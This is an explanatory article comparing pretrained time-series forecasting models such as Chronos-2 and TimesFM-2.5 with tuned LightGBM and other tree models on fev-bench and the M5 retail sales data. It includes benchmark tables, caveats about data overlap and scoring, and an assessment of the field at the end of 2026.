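|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 39.3% | 27.2% | 28% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (trained on each task) | 32.2% | 20.5% | 0% |
| CatBoost (trained on each task) | 23.0% | 23.7% | 0% |
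| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 16.4% | 0% |

If a pretrained model was trained on one of the benchmark's tasks, the benchmark replaces its result on that task with Chronos-Bolt's, so overlap can't directly inflate the scores. Chronos-2 had no reported overlap, so its developers had not trained it on the benchmark's version of M5. They could still have trained it on the same sales at another frequency, such as monthly totals, because the rules do not count this as overlap.

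Judging by the scores, Chronos-2's error was about 15% lower than CatBoost's for point forecasts and 32% lower for quantiles, so the tree-based model was much further behind on uncertainty.

TabPFN-TS is a different kind of pretrained model. It forecasts with TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables, by treating each date as a row with calendar features. Boosted trees also predict from tables, so TabPFN-TS is a more direct alternative to them. Its error was about 8% lower than that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, for point forecasts and 24% lower for quantiles.

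Known inputs again made a large difference. On 42 tasks with inputs that change over time, such as prices or weather, using these inputs lowered Chronos-2's quantile loss by about 10% and TabPFN-TS's by about 13%. TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 did not use them in the benchmark.

The benchmark is weak evidence about M5. Shchur and colleagues give each series within a task equal weight instead of weighting it by dollar sales, and score quantiles only from 0.1 to 0.9. Data sets with more than 2,000 series have only one test period. Much less work also went into the tree models than in a competition. CatBoost took a median of 30 seconds per 100 series, including training. The benchmark covers energy, health, computing and retail, whereas M5 teams spent months on features and validation for one retailer.

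Many of the Amazon researchers who built Chronos-2 also built the benchmark. The results are public and other developers can submit models, which makes errors easier to find. But the benchmark's tasks could still favour the kind of model its designers had in mind.

### Tuned trees against pretrained models on M5

Iyer and Dabbeeru gave tree models a much better chance of forecasting well. They made 51 test runs to choose LightGBM's settings on M5 and trained a separate model for each store, with past sales, prices, events and SNAP days as inputs. Tuning lowered LightGBM's M5 error by 8% on the periods used to choose the settings and by 6% on the next period. They then compared LightGBM with pretrained models on all 30,490 product-store series over four 28-day periods between November 2015 and February 2016.

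The table gives the average error over all aggregation levels; lower is better. The Dominick's column is the average of the six product categories.

| Forecast | M5 | Favorita | Breakfast foods | Dominick's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned LightGBM | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.494 | 0.602 |
| Average of LightGBM and a tuned neural network | 0.658 | 0.403 | 0.469 | 0.581 |
| TimesFM-2.5, sales only | 0.964 | 0.518 | 0.691 | 0.807 |
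| TimesFM-2.5 with known inputs | 0.982 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.685 |
| Chronos-Bolt, sales only | 1.184 | 0.595 | 0.722 | 1.046 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.146 | 0.662 | 1.038 | 1.153 |

On M5, TimesFM-2.5's error was 38% higher than LightGBM's, and Chronos-Bolt did slightly worse than repeating last week's sales. TimesFM-2.5 beat LightGBM only on breakfast foods, where data on planned promotions lowered its error by 30%. Any M5 data in its training set would have helped it, so overlap can't explain why it lost on M5.

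The tree models in this test were strong by M5 standards. LightGBM scored 0.551 (lower is better) over the public leaderboard period, 25 April to 22 May 2016. Im's winning method from the accuracy track scored 0.634 over the same period when Ma and Fildes ran it.

But the test did not suit pretrained models, because Iyer and Dabbeeru forecast sales of each product in each store and added up the results to get the totals. Small errors shared across these forecasts therefore mattered more at the higher levels, as they did for many M5 teams. For product-store sales, TimesFM-2.5 was about as useful as LightGBM. When they averaged each model with the same neural network, the error was 0.832 with TimesFM-2.5 and 0.836 with LightGBM. The large gap in the overall score must therefore come mainly from the totals. In the uncertainty track, a team could have used a pretrained model to forecast the totals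 directly.

The pretrained models did worse on long forecasts. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt had errors of 1.71 and 1.84 on 364-day forecasts of the M5 data, compared with 1.06 for the seasonal naive forecast and 0.84 for LightGBM.

*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) also reports better results for tree-based models, this time against neural networks trained on the retailer's own data. XGBoost and LightGBM clearly outperformed networks such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer in most of its tests.

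### The position at the end of 2026

Pretrained models have continued to improve since these tests began. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports a fev-bench ranking in which TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 took the first five of 29 places. TabPFN-3.5 itself came sixth, although it had no special training on time series.

For a new forecasting problem with little history or few series, a pretrained model is now a better first choice than boosted trees with standard settings, especially if the user needs quantiles. For a large retailer with years of sales data, the direct evidence still favors tuned trees. That evidence comes from point forecasts and leaves out some leading pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. Iyer and Dabbeeru did test Timestral, which Mistral released in October 2026, and found it slightly less accurate on M5 than TimesFM-2.5.

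None of these studies compares the newest pretrained models with tuned trees on M5's nine quantiles at all 12 levels. The pretrained models would need little computing for such a test. Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series on fev-bench, using one mid-range graphics processor. At that speed, it could forecast all 42,840 M5 series in about six minutes.
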